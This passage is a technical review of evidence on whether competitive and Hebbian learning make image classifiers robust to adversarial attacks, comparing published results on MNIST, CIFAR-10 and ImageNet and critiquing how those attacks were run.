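Testing whether the lack of labels protects a network requires comparing two networks that both learn by backpropagation, one with labels and one without. Bakiskan and colleagues made a similar comparison. They used the same encoder with two different decoders, one trained jointly with the classifier, using labels, and the other trained to reconstruct the original image, without labels. A classifier trained on labels followed each decoder.

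| Decoder training | Clean accuracy | Lowest accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 80.06% | 39.53% |
| Without labels | 80.03% | 30.01% |

Clean accuracy was almost identical, but the network with the label-free decoder was less robust by 9.5 points, the opposite of what we would expect if the lack of labels protected. This doesn't prove that labels protect, because the two networks faced different attacks. When a decoder reproduces the image well, an attacker can treat the encoder and decoder as if they did nothing and calculate the gradient of the classifier alone. That shortcut reduced the label-free version's accuracy to 30.01%, but the label-trained version's only to 79.48%, presumably because its decoder doesn't reproduce the image. A better attack on the label-trained version might close the gap.

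Other label-free features have not shown general protection either. SoftHebb was more robust than its K-means and principal component controls, which also learned without labels, though those controls had flaws. *Inference via sparse coding in a hierarchical vision model* (2022) compared two label-free methods, sparse coding and independent component analysis. Independent components classified images better, but only sparse coding could infer deleted parts of an image, and sparser codes could fill in larger gaps. How a label-free method represents an image evidently matters a good deal.

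A model that Schott, Rauber, Bethge and Brendel published in 2018 gives a more favourable result. Paiton and colleagues, who analyse it alongside their own model, describe its robustness on MNIST as provable. The model has ten autoencoders, one for each digit. To classify an image, it searches for the hidden activations that let each autoencoder reconstruct the image best, then compares how well the ten fit the image. Labels sort the training images into ten groups, but no autoencoder learns to tell one digit from another.

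That model makes sparsity look less essential. Its search minimises the same quantity as sparse coding, except that the penalty on activity is $\sum_j a_j^2$ instead of $\sum_j |a_j|$. The squared penalty shrinks activations without setting them to zero. For example, if a single unit's dictionary pattern has length 1 and a match of 0.3 with the image, and $\lambda = 0.5$, the absolute penalty gives an activation of 0 and the squared penalty gives 0.15. In both methods the units reconstruct the image together, so each unit's activation depends on what the others already account for. Paiton and colleagues suggest that this joint reconstruction may be the key to robustness in general. This is plausible, but the failure of LCANets under white-box attack shows that reconstruction by competing units isn't sufficient.

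### An experiment that would separate them

Winner-take-all autoencoders would be useful here because they learn by backpropagation, with competition and without labels. A researcher could use backpropagation to train two classifiers and two autoencoders, one of each with a competitive hidden layer, giving all four networks the same width and weight vectors of length 1. The researcher could then freeze the hidden weights and test each set with four activation functions, training a new readout each time.

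| Activation at test time | Do units compete? | Is the activity sparse? |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with a small base | Yes | No |
| A fixed threshold for each unit | No | Yes |
| k-WTA | Yes | Yes |
| ReLU with a low threshold | No | No |

Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the 16 results:

- **Competition at test time:** softmax and k-WTA do better than the other two, whichever weights they use.
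- **Sparse activity:** the fixed threshold does as well as k-WTA when both leave the same number of units active, and softmax does worse.
- **No labels:** both autoencoders do better than both classifiers under every activation.
- **Weights formed by competition:** the two networks trained with competition do better under every activation, with or without labels.

The attacks would have to include a query-based one, because k-WTA and hard thresholds are both prone to gradient masking. The models compared should also have similar clean accuracy, which may be difficult to achieve with softmax.

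Adding SoftHebb's weights as a fifth set would test whether the Hebbian rule itself contributes to robustness. If they were clearly more robust than the competitive autoencoder's weights under the same activation, then competition, sparsity and the lack of labels wouldn't be enough to explain the result.

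## Does the advantage survive in deeper networks and on harder images?

There is little evidence that the advantage survives in deeper networks or on harder images. Unsupervised competitive networks with several layers now classify photographs fairly well, but the best-known papers on them report no tests against attacks. Most robustness tests on photographs used networks that learned their features partly or wholly from labels.

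### Why digits suit a single layer

MNIST digits are centred, similar in size and always white on black. Two handwritten 7s therefore share many white pixels, and the average of a hundred similar 7s still looks like a 7. SoftHebb's units learn averages like this.

Photographs of one class may have almost nothing in common pixel by pixel. A black cat on a white sofa and a white cat on a dark lawn are nearly negatives of each other. In a two-pixel version, an edge that is light on the left is (1, 0) and one that is light on the right is (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), or about (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to unit length. A unit with those weights has a cosine of 0.71 with each edge and 1 with a uniform grey patch, so it responds best to an image with no edge.

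Adding units helps, since each edge can then have its own prototype, but the number of prototypes needed grows very quickly. An object 16 pixels across can sit in 17 × 17 = 289 places in a 32 × 32 image. With ten poses and five kinds of lighting, one object would need 14,450 prototypes even against a fixed background, compared with the 2,000 units in the SoftHebb network for MNIST.

Journé and colleagues measured the single layer's accuracy in *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*. It reached 43.9% on CIFAR-10, against 55.7% for backpropagation, and 36.9% against 50.0% on STL-10, a set of larger photographs with few labels. Adding a second fully connected competitive layer lowered accuracy to 32.9% on CIFAR-10 and 31.5% on STL-10. These results fit the explanation, but low accuracy is only indirect evidence about how the images cluster, and backpropagation also does poorly with a single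 fully connected layer.

### SoftHebb with several layers

Journé and colleagues replaced the fully connected layer with convolutional layers. The first layer's filters learn from 5 × 5 pixel patches taken from all over the image. An edge or a spot of colour recurs in many photographs even when whole objects don't, so patches are a better match for a method that learns averages.

They also changed the learning rule. The most active unit keeps the SoftHebb update, and every other unit gets its negative:

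$$\Delta w_{ij} = \pm\,\eta\, y_j\,(x_i - u_j w_{ij})$$

In the earlier two-unit example, SoftHebb turned the second unit slightly towards the image, by (0.016, 0). The new rule turns it away by the same amount, so the units repel each other, much as they do under Krotov and Hopfield's rule.

Each layer learned from a single pass through the unlabelled images and was then frozen while the next one learned. Each new layer had four times as many filters as the previous one and half its resolution. The networks had three hidden layers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, four for STL-10 and five for ImageNet, plus a linear readout trained on labels. The table shows clean accuracy.

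| Dataset | Multilayer SoftHebb | Same layout, backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.35% | 99.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.31% | 83.97% |
| STL-10 | 76.23% | 74.51% |
| Imagenette | 80.98% | 85.30% |
| ImageNet | 27.3% | Not run |

The win on STL-10 is probably due to its shortage of labels, which hurts backpropagation more than it hurts unsupervised learning. On ImageNet, 27.3% is about twice what the same network scored with random, untrained weights (14.0%), but far below what modern networks score.

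Soft competition matters more on photographs than on digits. With one convolutional layer on CIFAR-10, soft competition reached 71.10% accuracy and hard competition 62.69%, slightly below the 63.93% reached with random weights. Miconi (2021), in *Hebbian learning with gradients*, had found that the higher layers of Hebbian networks tend to learn large, simple shapes such as blobs, which explains why adding layers had lowered accuracy.

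Hard competition has since improved. *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) reports 75.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using the three-layer design of Journé and colleagues with hard WTA, lateral inhibition and a different Hebbian rule. Backpropagation reached the same accuracy in that design, but after only 20 epochs. Journé and colleagues got 83.97% with backpropagation, so the tie may be partly due to an undertrained baseline. *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (2026) also reports clean accuracy comparable to backpropagation's on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100.

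### The missing attack

*Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback* contains no robustness test in its main text or appendix. Journé and colleagues mention robustness only as a finding about the single-layer network. They used a form of PGD only to draw the pattern each unit prefers.

The single-layer result may not carry over, because the deeper network lacks most of what might have protected the shallow one. The deeper network uses softmax only for learning. To pass signals forward, each unit subtracts the layer's mean activity, sets negative results to zero and raises the rest to a power. Journé and colleagues had good reason to avoid passing softmax outputs forward, since doing so cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.31% to 54.05%.

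Subtracting the mean can magnify an attack. Suppose a unit's sum is 1.0 and the layer's mean is 0.8, so the difference is 0.2. If an attacker raises the sum by 5% without moving the mean, the difference becomes 0.25, a rise of 25%. The second layer's power of 1.4 turns that into a rise of 37%, which passes to the next layer. But a disturbance that raises every unit's sum by the same amount cancels out, so a network like this could well tolerate a change in overall brightness and still be easy to attack.

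The weights also differ. Each prototype in the shallow network has length 1, but the deeper network was most accurate when only some of its weight vectors had settled at length 1. The theory of normalised averages therefore doesn't describe all of the deeper network's features.

None of this shows that multilayer SoftHebb is fragile. An attack would be fairly easy to run, since the code is public and the forward activation is continuous. The first layer's activation uses a power of 0.7, which has a very steep slope near zero, so it would be sensible to check any gradient-based attack against a query-based one.

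### A winner at every position

*A Robust Learning Method for Deep Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Competitive Learning* (Shinozaki, 2022) used hard competition on ImageNet. At each position in the image, all the filters in a convolutional layer receive the same patch, and the one with the largest weighted sum wins. The winner adds a small multiple of the patch to its weights and rescales them to length 1, while the other filters don't change. A "conscience" term handicaps filters that win too often, so that a few of them don't win every patch.

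With 32 filters, the layer passes forward a list of 32 numbers at each position, with a 1 for the winner and 0 for the rest. Max-pooling then merges the lists from neighbouring positions, so the merged list for a 3 × 3 block can contain up to nine ones.

Shinozaki split each image into brightness, red-green and blue-yellow channels and processed them separately, imitating the visual system. This mattered a lot. The correct class was among the network's top five guesses for 33.77% of images with separate channels, but for only 18.66% when the same channels were combined. A larger version reached 40.73%, against 49.02% for AlexNet, an early deep network trained by backpropagation. (SoftHebb's 27.3% counts only the first guess, so it isn't comparable.)

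Despite the title, Shinozaki reports no measurement of robustness and says that a quantitative evaluation had not yet been done. The claimed robustness is therefore still only expected, as it was in Shinozaki's earlier *Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Method using Hierarchical Competitive Learning*.

A careless test of this network would produce a spectacular result, because hard competition leaves PGD with no gradient to follow.

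Shinozaki's rescaling of patches is also a specific reason to expect weakness. It subtracts each patch's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If the pixels in a patch of clear sky have a standard deviation of 0.02, an attacker with ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, can add a pattern about one and a half times as strong as the patch's own variation. Rescaling makes this faint pattern as strong as the edge of a building before it reaches the filters, so an attacker could probably choose the winner across much of the sky.

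### When the attacker follows the training signal

Some networks that avoid backpropagation have published attack results. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (Lin and Sengupta, 2025) compares four ways of training the same networks. The accuracies below are for the paper's spiking network without recurrent connections on clean CIFAR-10 images.

| Method | How a layer learns about the error | Clean accuracy |
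|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Backwards through the network's real weights | 74.50% |
| Feedback alignment | Backwards through fixed random weights | 71.16% |
| Direct feedback alignment | Straight from the output, through fixed random weights | 68.20% |
| Local error | From its own guess at the label, made with fixed random weights | 63.20% |

All four methods use labels, and none of them makes units compete for the right to learn.

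Lin and Sengupta first attacked each network with the error signal from its own training method. The three local methods lost a smaller share of their accuracy than backpropagation on all the datasets, most clearly on CIFAR-10. But random feedback weights give an attacker bad directions. Suppose raising a unit raises the loss, with a weight of 0.5, but the random feedback weight for that unit is −0.3. The attacker will conclude that raising the unit lowers the loss and push the pixels the wrong way. In one test, Lin and Sengupta replaced the real weights in the backward pass with random ones, one layer at a time, and FGSM got weaker with each replacement, levelling off after four layers.

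Their hybrid attack copies the trained weights into a second network of the same layout, calculates the gradient there by ordinary backpropagation, and tries the resulting images on the original. When the attacker has the weights, the two networks compute the same function, so the hybrid is a standard white-box attack with the right gradient, although they present it as exploiting transfer between networks.

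It did more damage to the locally trained networks on every dataset. Lin and Sengupta conclude that the apparent lead over backpropagation was largely an artefact, so a ranking that puts the local methods first is weak evidence that they are robust.

The true ranking is unclear for two reasons. First, the tests measured the share of accuracy lost, which can make networks that start with lower accuracy look more robust, and on CIFAR-10 local error started 11 points below backpropagation. Second, the PGD attack took only three steps of 0.07. Starting from the original image, these can change a pixel by at most 0.21, although the MNIST tests allowed changes of up to 96/255, or 0.38.

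For unsupervised competition, the study is mainly a warning about method. Moraitis and colleagues avoided this mistake when testing SoftHebb, because they computed their PGD attacks from the loss of the finished network.

### Recent tests of Hebbian features

Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026) ran the kind of attack missing from *Activation Learning by Local Competitions* in *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations*. Their hidden layers use the same update, in which each unit subtracts what the whole layer already accounts for, but also reset any weight that becomes negative to zero.

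They used 40 steps of PGD to attack three networks: their own, one trained with backpropagation, and one trained with Krotov and Hopfield's rule. Their own network's accuracy stayed roughly level up to ε = 0.1 and then declined steadily, while the backpropagation network's accuracy dropped sharply. Krotov and Hopfield's network held up fairly well under FGSM, but its accuracy also dropped sharply under PGD. If that holds in general, competition during learning isn't enough to protect a network, and the details of the learning rule matter a great deal.

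The advantage may not hold in general, because all three networks in this test were limited to non-negative weights. That limit cut backpropagation's clean accuracy on MNIST from 98.26% to 94.47%. It also removes the negative weights that Krotov and Hopfield's anti-Hebbian step is meant to create. Inoue and colleagues don't name the dataset they attacked, but it was almost certainly MNIST, since they have no CIFAR-10 result for Krotov and Hopfield's network under this limit. They describe no restarts or query-based attack, and an ineffective attack would also produce a curve that stays level as ε grows.

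Inoue and colleagues measured clean accuracy in their tests of depth. With the limit on weights, Krotov and Hopfield's rule fell to 30.02% on MNIST with two layers, while the new rule still reached 91.33% with ten. On CIFAR-10, the new rule reached only 46.07% even without the limit, so, like single-layer SoftHebb, it does poorly on photographs.

The other recent test used common corruptions instead of attacks. *RECAP* (Zhang, 2026) feeds MNIST digits into 1,024 randomly connected units that never learn, then sorts each unit's average activity into one of eight levels. For each digit class, a Hebbian rule records which pairs of units tend to share a level. A new image gets the label of the class whose record it matches best. Each training image updates the record for its labeled class, so the records aren't learned without supervision.

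Zhang tested the system on 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and fog, and scored each one by

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\text{rise in the network's error rate}}{\text{rise in AlexNet's error rate}}$$

RECAP's relative error averaged 34.1%, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary network with one hidden layer, but its error rate on clean digits was 11.7%, compared with 1.9%. On Gaussian noise, the relative errors were 10% for RECAP and 41% for the ordinary network. If AlexNet's error rate rose by 20 points, RECAP would get 13.7% of the noisy digits wrong and the ordinary network 10.1%. RECAP's accuracy is more stable, but on this kind of noise it is higher only if AlexNet's error rate rises by more than about 32 points.

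### Competition inside a deep classifier

The clearest results on photographs come from Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow (2022), in *Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations*. They modified the first six layers of VGG-16, a deep convolutional network, and trained it on CIFAR-10 with labels. Besides minimising classification error, the training objective rewarded strengthening the most active 10% of filters in each modified layer and weakening the rest. This adapts the Hebbian/anti-Hebbian idea described earlier so that backpropagation can optimise it. Divisive normalisation and a threshold then suppressed the weaker activations.

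They removed the components one at a time. The attack column shows accuracy at ε = 2/255.

| Network | Clean | Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG-16 | 92.5% | 26.6% | 10.4% |
| Full method | 87.3% | 64.0% | 21.5% |
| Without the Hebbian reward | 89.7% | 50.4% | 8.8% |
| Without divisive normalisation | 90.4% | 46.7% | 12.3% |
| Without the threshold | 89.9% | 37.5% | 3.7% |

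The third row helps separate the effect of the weights from that of the activation function. Without the Hebbian reward, the network keeps its competitive activations but learns its weights in the ordinary way. It withstood noise far better than the ordinary network but did slightly worse under attack. In this design, then, competitive activations alone gave a good deal of protection against noise, but the gain under attack also needed the Hebbian training. The threshold mattered most, and it isn't competition in the strict sense, since it compares one filter's responses at different positions.

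Cekic and colleagues found that gradient-free attacks did no better than gradient-based ones, which is some evidence against gradient masking. However, they did not describe an attack that replaces the threshold, the component most likely to interfere with gradients, with a smooth substitute.

The gain is also small by the standards of adversarial training. Cekic and colleagues' network kept 21.5% accuracy at ε = 2/255. Under perturbations about four times as large, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 44.04%, and the best rival defence in Panousis and colleagues' 2021 comparison kept 65.88%. The last two figures are old, so they are a minimum for what the strongest defences can do today. RobustBench, a public benchmark based on AutoAttack, ranks newer defences.

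### Where researchers have looked

The table covers this section's networks and the main ones from earlier sections. "Labels" marks networks that learned their features at least partly from labels. Most reports that label-free competition withstands attacks better than backpropagation come from shallow networks on MNIST-like images. The main exception is the sparse encoder of Bakiskan and colleagues, which also used randomness and a guaranteed threshold.

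| Network | Data | Depth | Perturbation | Attack strength | Baseline | Advantage reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larisch and colleagues | MNIST | One spiking layer | Erased ink | Random | LeNet 5 and VGG13 | Over LeNet 5 only |
| Moraitis and colleagues | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | One hidden layer | Noise; changes up to ε | PGD, 200 steps, 5 restarts | Backpropagation | Yes |
| Inoue and colleagues | Almost certainly MNIST | Probably one hidden layer | Changes up to ε | PGD, 40 steps | Backpropagation, no negative weights | Yes |
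| Zhang (labels) | Corrupted MNIST | Random units and prototypes | 15 corruptions | No attack | Ordinary network, AlexNet | Smaller rise in error, worse on clean images |
| Bakiskan and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Sparse encoder before a deep classifier | ε = 8/255 | Adaptive and transfer attacks | Adversarial training | Slightly worse on CIFAR-10, better on Imagenette |
| Teti | Video clips | Sparse layer in a convolutional network | Changes up to ε | White-box PGD | Convolutional network | No |
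| Cekic and colleagues (labels) | CIFAR-10 | Six competitive layers in VGG-16 | Noise; ε = 2/255 | AutoAttack | Ordinary VGG-16 | Yes |
| Xiao and colleagues (labels) | CIFAR-10 | Deep, k-WTA throughout | ε = 0.031 | Adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues | ReLU network | Yes at first, then disproved |
| Gao and Spratling (labels) | ImageNet | Deep | Changes up to ε | FGSM and PGD | Same classifiers without competition | Yes |
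| Lin and Sengupta (labels, no competition) | MNIST, CIFAR-10, gesture recordings | Two or three convolutional layers | Changes up to ε | FGSM, three-step PGD | Backpropagation | Largely an artefact |
| Journé and colleagues | MNIST to ImageNet | Three to five hidden layers | None | None | Backpropagation, clean images only | Not tested |
| Shinozaki | ImageNet | Three convolutional layers | None | None | AlexNet, clean images only | Not tested |
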